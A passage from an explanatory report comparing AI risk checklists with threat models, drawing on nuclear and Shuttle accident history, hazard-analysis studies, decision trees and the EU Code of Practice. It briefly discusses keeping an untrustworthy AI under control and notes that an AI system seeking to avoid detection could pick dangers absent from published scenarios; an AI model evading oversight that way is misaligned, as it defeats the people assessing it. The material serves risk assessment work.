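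A grid then combines the likelihood and severity bands into one of ten risk levels. The grid is a risk matrix whose categories are ranges of odds and harm rather than words such as "unlikely", and its severity scale runs up to global catastrophe. A workbook collects the estimates, evidence and assumptions and produces a report card for the whole system.

The breadth has a cost. Murray and colleagues describe the resulting choice of scenarios as systematic but potentially overwhelming.

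### Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports, which began in February 2026, also use threat models, but their reasoning is mostly qualitative. Each report explains what the company's models can do, how they could cause harm and which safeguards are in place, then gives an overall assessment of the risk. Anthropic said it would publish one every three to six months, removing some passages for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets. The format grew out of a May 2025 report on safeguards, which the company had found useful for its own understanding.

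A written argument can include evidence that is hard to turn into a probability, such as interviews with staff or a strange episode during testing. A written argument also suits dangers from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. SaferAI's method compares the risk with and without AI, but these dangers don't exist without AI.

The drawback is that a verdict such as "very low" is difficult to prove wrong, as Murray and colleagues say of qualitative predictions in general. If a quantitative model predicts that losses will rise tenfold and they don't rise at all, its authors know they need to revise it. Verbal labels can also mean different things to different readers. Anthropic's reports do have to describe any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry, which gives critics something more definite to check.

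### What the three methods require

All three need far more work than a questionnaire:

| | Staff | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's method | Specialists in both AI and the type of attack, plus people trained in forecasting to lead discussions | Crime statistics, past cases and benchmark scores | Up to a month of part-time work per expert for one scenario |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | Assessors who know the system, and experts on the parts of society it could affect | Test results where they exist, and documented judgement elsewhere | Depends on how many dangers the assessors follow up |
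| Risk Reports | The developer's own specialists, and sometimes outside reviewers | Internal test results, details of safeguards and confidential company information | A new report every three to six months |

At SaferAI's rate, running all nine cyber scenarios with nine human experts could take up to 81 person-months of part-time work. This is the main reason for trying simulated experts, which can produce thousands of estimates quickly. Qualified experts are also scarce, and Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse for biology because fewer specialists understand both biology and AI.

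A lack of data can be a bigger obstacle than a lack of staff. Criminals don't publish their failed attacks, and many victims keep successful ones quiet, so even the baseline for a common crime such as ransomware is uncertain. For biological weapons, there are few past attacks to learn from, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic supported an extensive trial, but the results were ambiguous.

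## Do threat models catch rare catastrophes better?

No AI catastrophe has yet tested a threat model, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Nuclear engineers have used scenario-based risk assessment for about fifty years, long enough to compare some of their estimates with what happened. NASA mostly didn't use this method until after it lost a Space Shuttle.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

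The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. His team used event trees and fault trees to analyse two reactors, at Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. There was almost no record of serious accidents at commercial plants, so they worked from how often pumps and valves failed and how often people made mistakes. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

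Until then, regulators had worried mostly about a sudden break in one of a reactor's largest pipes. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk.

On 28 March 1979, a routine disturbance at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned into a small leak. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

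The team had foreseen much of this. Its event trees included the loss of the water supply and a relief valve that sticks open. The presidential commission that investigated the accident noted that US reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and that, based on the study's figures, people should have expected an accident of this kind.

The team had not foreseen what the operators did. It had estimated how often staff would skip a step or leave a valve in the wrong position, but paid little attention to the chance that they would misunderstand the situation and switch off working equipment. Its figures also came from reactors of a different design, whose relief valves opened less often.

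The industry had also missed a warning from an earlier incident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there cut back the emergency cooling too. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage.

In 1978, a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis had already praised the study's method but thought the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The panel couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, the accident renewed interest in the method, because the event trees had pointed to accidents of that kind.

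### Predicted and observed core melts

Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. Three accidents have melted the cores of large power reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted.

| | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years (approximate) | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Accidents expected at 1 in 20,000 | 0.25 | 1 |
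| Accidents that happened | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of at least that many if the estimate is right | 22% | 8% |

The American record is consistent with the estimate. The worldwide record suggests that the true rate was higher, perhaps three times the estimate, or five times if we count reactors instead of accidents. Including early prototypes, such as the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, which partly melted in 1966, would widen the gap.

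Defenders of the study point out that Rasmussen's team never claimed to describe Chernobyl, a Soviet-designed plant without a Western-style containment building, whose operators had disabled safety systems. This is a fair defence of the study's arithmetic, but an estimate of how often reactors melt down also needs to include accidents at plants nobody had analysed properly.

At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power and a tsunami then flooded nearly all the backup generators. An analyst who treated the generators' failures as independent would have thought this almost impossible. But in 2008, three years before the disaster, the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far above the 5.7 metres the plant could withstand. Its managers doubted the calculation and asked for more study. The company had identified the scenario but failed to respond to it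 adequately.

Even so, an estimate that is off by a factor of three to five is good for an event with almost no history. By comparison, a risk matrix category such as "improbable" can cover a thousandfold range.

### The Space Shuttle

The estimates for the Space Shuttle before the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 were much worse. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

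The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. The chance of at least two disasters was less than 1 in a million by the managers' estimate and about 39% by the engineers'.

The 1 in 100,000 figure didn't come from a probabilistic risk assessment, though people sometimes cite it as a failure of that method. NASA had lost interest in such calculations after some discouraging estimates for the Apollo programme, and relied mainly on FMEA and a list of critical parts. The rubber seal that failed on *Challenger* was on that list, in the category for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. That category also included hundreds of other parts, and the list didn't show which were most likely to fail.

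Simply counting past failures would have given a better estimate. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate to 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

NASA took up scenario-based assessment after the *Challenger* accident. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat and found that about 15% of them accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile damage. One of the main dangers they considered was debris, including insulation from the fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of that insulation hit a panel on the leading edge of *Columbia*'s left wing, and the Shuttle broke up on re-entry. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had identified the source of danger, but they had analysed damage to the tiles, not to the panel that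 failed.

By the end of the programme, NASA's analysts had used a scenario-based model to estimate in hindsight that the risk of the earliest flights was about 1 in 10.

### FMEA and STPA on the same system

These histories can't show what another method would have found in the same plant or spacecraft. To learn that, researchers have to analyse one system with both methods. Most such studies compare FMEA with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT.

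An STPA analyst starts with the losses to prevent, whereas an FMEA analyst asks how each part can fail. The STPA analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information those controllers receive. For every control action, the analyst asks what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead to each unsafe action. Three Mile Island fits this approach well, since the operators cut the cooling when it was unsafe, partly because of a misleading light.

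STPA doesn't assign probabilities, so it is closer to the scenario-writing part of a threat model than to a full threat model. Comparing STPA with FMEA therefore tests how well each method finds dangers, not how well it ranks them.

In a 2012 MIT thesis, Vincent Balgos applied STPA to a machine that analyses blood samples. A team had already spent months on an FMEA of the machine and found 75 scenarios. Balgos, who was still learning STPA, found 175 in about two weeks. Nine of these, all missed by the FMEA, could lead to a fault behind a real product recall. But Balgos had the benefit of hindsight about the machine, and finding more scenarios doesn't necessarily make an analysis better.

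Leveson also describes a blind test by the Electric Power Research Institute. Specialists in several methods analysed the same nuclear plant system without knowing that it had already had an incident. By Leveson's account, only the STPA team found the scenario that had occurred. This is close to the ideal test, although it covers a single incident and Leveson has an obvious stake in the result.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA using 21 students, randomly divided into three groups of seven. They applied the methods to the software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. With STPA, the students identified more distinct safety requirements than with FMEA or fault trees, but the analysis took longer. The experiment counted these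 requirements, which are rules the software must follow, and didn't directly count hazards. Beginners' results also may not predict what experienced teams would find.

An industrial case study gave a more even result. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions. Both found hazards of almost every type, but STPA found more involving software errors or interactions between components, while FMEA found more involving the failure of a single component. Teikari's 2014 review of both methods for use in nuclear control systems also reports that, in some systems, STPA has found faults that traditional methods overlooked.

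For AI, interactions probably matter more than broken components, because a model can help an attacker without malfunctioning. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to a published safety argument for keeping an untrustworthy AI system under control, and identifies causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. It doesn't test whether a second team using another method would find the same causes.

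STPA can also miss hazards. An analyst who leaves the training process out of the control diagram will not find the hazards that begin there. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extended the method to cover how developers collect data and train a model. The standard version found only some of the hazards that the extended one did, but the extended one took more time and was more complicated to use.

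### Scenarios nobody wrote down

None of these studies can measure how many hazards both methods missed. The NRC divides this uncertainty, known as completeness uncertainty, into two kinds. The first comes from known omissions, such as earthquakes left out of a study to save time, and analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk from them. The second comes from scenarios nobody thought of.

Two independent lists allow a rough estimate of the second kind. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many in a second catch have marks. The two hospital teams in Shebl's study each listed 50 ways for a drug process to fail, and 17 were on both lists. If the teams had worked independently and every failure had been equally easy to find, the total would be:

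50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

The teams found 83 different failures between them, so about 64 would be missing from both lists. The true number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same failures, and unusual failures are harder to imagine than common ones.

The main evidence about Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios is that none has happened yet. If nothing has happened in N years, we can be 95% confident that the yearly rate is below about 3/N. After 400 reactor-years without a core melt, that limit would have been about 1 in 133 per reactor-year, or 150 times the estimate in the Reactor Safety Study. Experience alone therefore could not have ruled out that the missing scenarios were far more dangerous than the listed ones.

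### When the model itself may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg took this problem further in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in very small probabilities, such as physicists' estimates of the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Such an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability of a disaster X is:

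P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is 0.1%.

- If the analysis is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 1 in a billion
- If the analysis is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a million

The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the analysis until it gives 1 in a trillion would therefore barely change the total, but cutting the chance of a flaw to 0.01% would reduce the total tenfold.

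Careful work sometimes contains serious flaws. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American weapons designers predicted that a new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

The weak point in the argument is the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, which is usually a guess. Someone could use the same 0.1% to claim that a new spreadsheet program has a 1 in a million chance of destroying civilisation. We have good reasons, apart from any formal analysis, to use a far smaller number for a spreadsheet, but people disagree about how strong those reasons are for a powerful new AI model. An analysis can also be flawed because it is too pessimistic, and correcting it would then lower the estimated risk.

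Correcting for the same chance of a flaw also matters less when the estimated risk is larger, and it barely changes an estimate of 1 in 100. Possible flaws are therefore a bigger problem for someone who uses a threat model to prove that a system is extremely safe than for someone who uses one to look for dangers.

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, but only if the flaws are unrelated. Two threat models that rely on the same benchmark, or on the same few experts, could easily both be wrong for the same reason.

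A points total has the same weakness, since the questionnaire behind it may also be flawed. Correcting for that possibility is hard because "low risk" is not a probability.

### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation" as a way to shrink the set of unimagined dangers. They base it on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. The Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a kind of attack that had never happened. It gave them a detailed account in which a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over the city.

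For AI, the process would repeat these steps:

1. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order and what could have stopped them.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The organisers combine these figures with estimates from real events and publish both the account and the new total.

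Over time, people imagine events that no one had imagined before, and they sometimes observe events they had only imagined. Carpenter and colleagues assume that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it.

Separating the people who write the stories from the underwriters is meant to limit exaggeration. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to believe it, while underwriters can give it a very low probability. The underwriters' task is still difficult because any one detailed story, such as a bomb at a particular corner on a particular Tuesday morning, has almost no chance of happening. They have to estimate the risk from the whole class of attacks the story represents, without counting that class again when a similar story arrives.

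The mathematical part compares this process with an analyst who doesn't speculate and notices only a share of the imagined risks. If event k happens λₖ times a year and does average damage ξₖ, and the analyst notices a share πₖ of that risk, the analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is too low by:

(1 − π₁)λ₁ξ₁ + (1 − π₂)λ₂ξ₂ + …

Suppose the writers have imagined two catastrophes. One has a 1 in 100 chance each year and would cost $20 billion, and the other has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would cost $500 billion. Their combined expected loss is $700 million a year. An analyst who notices 20% of such risks would estimate $140 million. The analyst would also estimate the standard deviation of annual losses at about $7 billion instead of about $16 billion. Nearly all of that variation comes from the rarer catastrophe.

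Carpenter and colleagues also show that speculation helps most in early rounds, and when other analysts notice little at first and learn slowly. Later rounds may add less, unless new kinds of danger keep appearing.

The results depend on generous assumptions. The underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, and the other analyst never estimates an imagined risk better than they do. Catastrophes arrive at random, so one attack doesn't make the next more likely. The comparison also leaves out events that neither side imagined. Under these assumptions, someone who ignores part of the risk will, almost by definition, underestimate the total.

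Underwriters may struggle to price an event that has never happened. If they put the probability of the rarer catastrophe in the example at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the estimated yearly loss rises to $5.2 billion, which is $4.5 billion too high. That error is eight times as large as that of the analyst who didn't speculate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an analyst who overlooks an exaggerated story may sometimes come closer to the truth. They also warn that speculating may make people overconfident about what they still haven't imagined.

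Publishing the accounts is also risky, because attackers could learn from them and an AI system that wanted to avoid detection could choose something that isn't in them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. Their article presents a proposal and a mathematical model but no trial, and they say the best way to find out whether the process is useless would be to run it.

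### Did the cyber risk models foresee 2026?

Murray and colleagues published SaferAI's study of cyberattacks in December 2025, so it can easily be checked against later events. By early September 2026, both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra could find unknown software flaws with very little human guidance.

In December 2025, the benchmark results the researchers used showed little sign of this. The best system they knew of had solved only five of BountyBench's flaw-finding tasks, with three attempts at each.

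The nine scenarios treat flaws unknown to the software's maker mainly as a tool for states. In the two attacks on electricity networks, highly capable institutions get in through such a flaw. In the two ransomware scenarios, criminals break in through websites and other exposed software, and the simulated experts saw turning published flaws into reliable attacks as the main technical obstacle. None of the scenarios is about a low-skilled attacker who uses AI to find many new flaws.

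One reason is that the researchers preferred attacks that were already common. This is a sensible way to estimate most of next year's losses, but it makes new kinds of attack less likely to be selected. Their first list of attack types included attacks through unknown flaws, but they later replaced it with fuller descriptions of whole attacks.

The study did better at predicting the effects of such an ability. One argument in the human experts' discussion was that AI would give criminals little extra help in gaining control of a network unless it could find new flaws. For the attack on a large electricity company, the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 couldn't help with sophisticated attacks, but an AI able to finish the benchmark probably could. The estimated damage rose accordingly. A reader in December 2025 could have learned from this which ability to watch for, but not when it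 would arrive.

| What the study assumed or estimated | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that could do every benchmark task was hypothetical | Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge it tried by April |
| State-level attackers were the main users of unknown flaws | AI systems could find such flaws with little human help |
| Attackers had full access to the AI's abilities | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations |
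| Defenders did not adapt | Those organisations used it to find and fix flaws first |

The last two rows make it impossible to check the damage estimates. The researchers wanted to know what attackers would do with unrestricted AI, but Anthropic restricted the AI, so low losses would not show that the estimates were too high.

The method is also limited because the study's scale ends with an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. Once a model can do every task in one benchmark, the estimates that depend on that benchmark can't rise, however much better the next model is. The scale is capped much like the categories of a risk matrix, although the researchers could move to a harder benchmark and ask the experts again.

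New types of attack are a deeper problem for SaferAI's method, which starts from a baseline without useful AI and multiplies it by the increase from AI. If nobody carries out a certain attack today, the baseline is zero, so the result is zero however large the increase. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say that entirely new threats need a different approach.

On the evidence of one study, the threat models described the consequences of the new ability better than they predicted who would have it. That is a small sample, and it is easy to pick out the relevant sentences in hindsight.

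### No direct comparison for AI

No published study appears to have had two teams assess the same AI system, one with a points questionnaire and the other with threat models, and then checked which team missed more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says the use of established hazard analysis on the most advanced AI is still comparatively limited. It also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so there are few real threat models to compare with scores.

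The case for threat models therefore rests on analogy. The nuclear record suggests that they can give roughly the right frequency for a disaster that has almost never happened, if analysts cover the scenarios that matter. The comparisons with FMEA suggest that looking at interactions finds dangers that a list of separate parts misses. But a reactor changes slowly and its parts have known failure rates, whereas an AI developer may release a much more capable model before anyone has finished analysing the last one.

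A fair test would have to start before the outcome is known. Two teams could assess each new model on the day of its release, one with a questionnaire and the other with threat models, and give their results to a third party. After a year or two, judges could compare the results with the incidents and capabilities discovered since. Catastrophes would still be too rare to count, but the test would show which team had more often identified the dangers that later appeared.

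## How could a checklist be changed so that it misses less?

A fair comparison would take years, but organisations can fix their questionnaires now. Each fix corrects a different cause of error, and most take staff time or send safe systems for further assessment.

### One severe answer decides

The simplest way to keep low scores from diluting a severe one is a rule like NIST's "high water mark", which puts a system in the top level if any answer is severe.

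The rule can produce many false alarms. Suppose a questionnaire has 50 items, and assessors wrongly give a safe system a severe answer on each item 2% of the time. If these errors are independent, a safe system has a 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, chance of avoiding them all, so the rule flags about 64% of safe systems. If one system in 1,000 is truly dangerous, staff will deal with about 635 false alarms for each real one, and they may stop taking the alarms seriously.

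Designers can apply the rule only to items where a severe answer means a catastrophe. They can also require a second assessor to reach the same severe answer independently:

| Items under the rule | Safe systems flagged by one assessor | Safe systems flagged if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |

Requiring a second assessor to agree also makes the rule miss more dangers. If each assessor recognises a real danger 90% of the time, both recognise it only 81% of the time. The figures in the last column are probably too favourable, because colleagues with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

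### Decision trees in software security

Some security teams have replaced scores with a short series of questions that leads directly to an action. The best-known method is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) argues that numbers are most useful when people have data and agree on how to measure, and that managing software flaws meets neither condition. It also points out that a CVSS score is accurate only to within half a point. A flaw that scores 8.9 is rated High, but it has about a 40% chance of belonging in the Critical band, which starts at 9.0.

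The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2022), has its own version of the tree. An analyst answers four questions about a flaw:

1. Are attackers already using it, has someone published a way to use it, or neither?
2. Can attackers automate the attack?
3. Would they gain partial or total control of the software?
4. Would the effect on essential services and public well-being be low, medium or high?

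The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

Unlike a sum, a decision tree lets its designers choose the outcome for every combination of answers, so they can allow for interactions and stop low answers from offsetting a severe one. In version 2 of SSVC, for example, a likely death or the likely failure of the organisation is enough to raise a flaw's priority, and a low rating for one doesn't offset a high rating for the other.

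But the designers can still choose outcomes that underrate new dangers. This is the part of CISA's tree for flaws with a high impact, which includes any flaw likely to cause several deaths:

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial or total control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attack method | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Published attack method | Track* | Attend | Attend |
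| Attacks under way | Attend | Act | Act |

No flaw can reach "Act" until attackers are using it. This rule makes sense for software patches, since an agency can't fix everything at once and can check for new attacks every day, but it would be a bad rule for a catastrophe that happens once. Designers of a tree for AI could ask about severity first and send every system that might cause mass casualties for a full assessment.

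Trees also have to be short, because each added question multiplies the number of paths. CISA's tree has 36 paths, but a tree for the 20-item questionnaire, with six possible answers per item, would have more than 3 quadrillion.

Assessors may still disagree about the answers. In a pilot of the first version of SSVC, six analysts each assessed nine flaws. Spring and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.81 on whether attackers were using a flaw. It was lowest, at 0.12, on how badly the flaw would affect safety, and a severe-answer rule relies on that judgement of harm to decide the result. Agreement on the final priority was 0.23 when the analysts played the software's supplier and 0.30 when they played its user. Five of the six had helped design the method, which probably raised these figures. The designers later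 made about ten changes but didn't repeat the test.

OWASP is working on an SSVC decision tree to accompany AIVSS, its score for flaws in AI agents. AIVSS rates how severe a flaw is but doesn't specify what a particular organisation should do about it. A hospital and an online shop might need to respond differently to the same High score, and OWASP wants the tree to turn severity bands into decisions that suit each of them. If the tree takes the AIVSS band as one of its inputs, though, errors in the score will carry over into the decision.

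### When nobody knows the answer

If an unknown answer counts as the worst one, a team can no longer lower its score by failing to investigate, as it can under the Canadian rule. This change has little effect without the severe-answer rule, because in a plain total System A would still be rated "low" if its 5 for mass casualties stood for "don't know".

Together, the two rules flag many more systems. If a checklist has four severe items and assessors answer "don't know" to each one 10% of the time, the rules would flag 34% of systems for unknown answers alone. The share would be higher early in a project, when less information exists. Teams would also have a reason to write "no" instead of "don't know", so designers should ask for evidence behind every low-scoring answer.

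Spring and colleagues suggest that the analyst record every answer that is still possible. The analyst can then follow each answer through the decision tree. If they all lead to the same action, the missing information doesn't matter, and if they don't, the analyst knows which question to investigate. CISA, by contrast, gives its analysts no "unknown" option, so they choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA says this requires reliable historical evidence, which doesn't exist for a new capability.

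### Severity bands without an upper limit

CISA's most severe band for harm to the public starts at "multiple fatalities", so a flaw that could kill five people is in the same band as one that could kill five million. Designers can correct this by dividing the top band into tenfold steps and adding another step whenever a worse outcome becomes plausible.

The extra steps must also be able to change the result. A disaster that kills 50 million people is six tenfold steps above one that kills 50, but at one point per step it adds only 6 more points to a total out of 100. It is better to estimate the expected loss from each danger separately.

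With no upper limit, however, speculative claims can dominate the ranking. If someone suggests that a system has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing 5 billion people, its expected loss is 5,000 deaths a year. If the true chance is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is only 5, and few assessors could tell the two probabilities apart. A high band is therefore a better reason to build a threat model than to ban a system.

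### Searching for unlisted dangers

A checklist also needs an open question, such as "What can this system do that earlier systems could not, and how could that cause severe harm?", because none of these repairs helps with a danger that isn't on the list. The assessor should have to record who searched, for how long and what they tried, because otherwise "nothing found" could mean that nobody looked. The answer shouldn't count toward a total in which good results on other items could offset it.

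Several independent searches are more likely to find a danger than one. If each has a 30% chance of finding a particular danger, two have a 51% chance and five have an 83% chance, although searchers with the same blind spots will do worse. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have published a growing number of catalogues of AI harms, which could give searchers ideas. But Ziosi's team considers methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for advanced models, whose abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software around them. A search that covers only the model could miss what it can do with a new tool. Each search takes specialists' time, as does checking its false leads.

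### Reassessment after a jump in ability

A correct checklist answer can go out of date. If a new ability is equally likely to appear at any time, a yearly review will find it six months after it appears, on average, and a half-yearly review three months after. Organisations can shorten the delay by also reassessing after events such as a new version, access to a new tool or an unexpected rise in general test scores.

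Assessors can repeat some checks more often than others. Spring and colleagues suggest looking for new attacks on a security flaw every day but reviewing its effect on public safety once a year. For an AI system, automated tests could run often and expert reviews less often. A reassessment after a jump in ability should include a new search for unlisted dangers, because the old questions may all get the same answers as before.

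### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines several of these repairs. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for developers of the most advanced models. It covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A full assessment has four stages:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company must always assess four listed risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others under five broad headings, from public health to "society as a whole", using sources such as past incidents and near misses.
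2. **Write scenarios.** For each risk, the company describes how the model could lead to harm.
3. **Analyse each risk.** The company tests the model, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It then models the paths to harm and estimates their probability and severity.
4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The company compares the model with risk tiers that it has defined mainly by capability. It must allow a safety margin for problems such as weak tests or later gains in ability.

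The company may proceed only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, so a good result for manipulation can't offset a bad one for cyberattacks. Because the overall risk counts, the company also has to consider a model that falls just short of several tiers at once.

The Code requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the new version. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

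Much still depends on the company's judgement, because the company sets its own tiers and decides how many scenarios are enough. It may also express its estimates as words such as "moderate" or as cells in a risk matrix, with the problems those formats have.

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding obligations in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's guide to the Code, the Commission's AI Office spent the first year treating companies that had signed but not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The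 office can now demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

There is little public evidence of how firms apply the Code, and no published study appears to have examined it. Companies give their full reports to the AI Office but only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI still covers manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators, which suggests that the Code has had some effect. METR (2025) has published an example framework based mainly on the Code, but for a hypothetical developer. Companies may need to change most in how they search for further risks, since every company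 that Stelling and colleagues rated was weak in this area.

### A cheap screen for many systems

The Code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter. An organisation with hundreds of small AI projects can't assess each one so thoroughly, but it can divide the work:

1. Each project team answers a short checklist. Any severe or unknown answer on a few critical items sends the system on, regardless of the total.
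2. A specialist spends about a day checking each of these systems and clears the obvious false alarms.
3. Threat modellers study the systems that remain.

Suppose there are 1,000 systems, nearly all of them safe, and four critical items, each with an independent 2% false-alarm rate. If no answers are unknown, the checklist sends about 78 safe systems to the specialist. If the specialist clears nine in ten, about eight reach the threat modellers. At nine person-months each, the upper end for one SaferAI scenario, those eight take 72 person-months. Assessing all 1,000 this way would take 9,000 person-months.

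Organisations can keep using the points total for ordinary problems, such as deciding which projects get help with privacy first. Dawes's results give some support for ranking such cases by a sum.

Under the Code, companies also run light, often automated tests at set points during a model's life, and the results can lead to a full assessment. But every model in this class needs a full assessment before release, even if it does well on the light tests.

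### If the screen misses the new danger

Using a checklist as a screen limits what threat modellers can catch, because they never see the systems it fails to send on. If the checklist sends on 20% of systems with an unlisted danger and the modellers recognise the danger in 80% of those, they catch 16% of such systems. Perfect threat modelling would raise that only to 20%.

One option is to skip the screen for the most capable models, where new abilities are most likely to appear first, and give them a full assessment. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This test needs no list of dangers, but it is crude. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the limit within a few years, which would make full assessments expensive. A small model for a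 specialised field such as biology could also be dangerous even if it is far below the limit.

Organisations can also fully assess a random sample of the systems that pass the checklist. In the example above, about 920 systems pass, so a 2% sample would contain 18. If 5% of the systems that pass have a serious unlisted problem, the sample has about a 60% chance of including at least one of them. If only one system has such a problem, the chance of including it is 2%. Random checks can therefore reveal that a checklist often misses something, but they are unlikely to find a single catastrophic system.

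Other people can refer a system for review even after it has passed the checklist. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and a complaints form for the public, and an organisation could set up a similar channel for its own staff. Referrals only work if somebody notices a warning sign.

When threat modellers find a new danger in one system, the organisation can add a question about it to the checklist and ask every team whose system has already passed to answer it. Asking 1,000 teams one more question takes little work, but the question comes too late if the first system with the danger has already caused a catastrophe.
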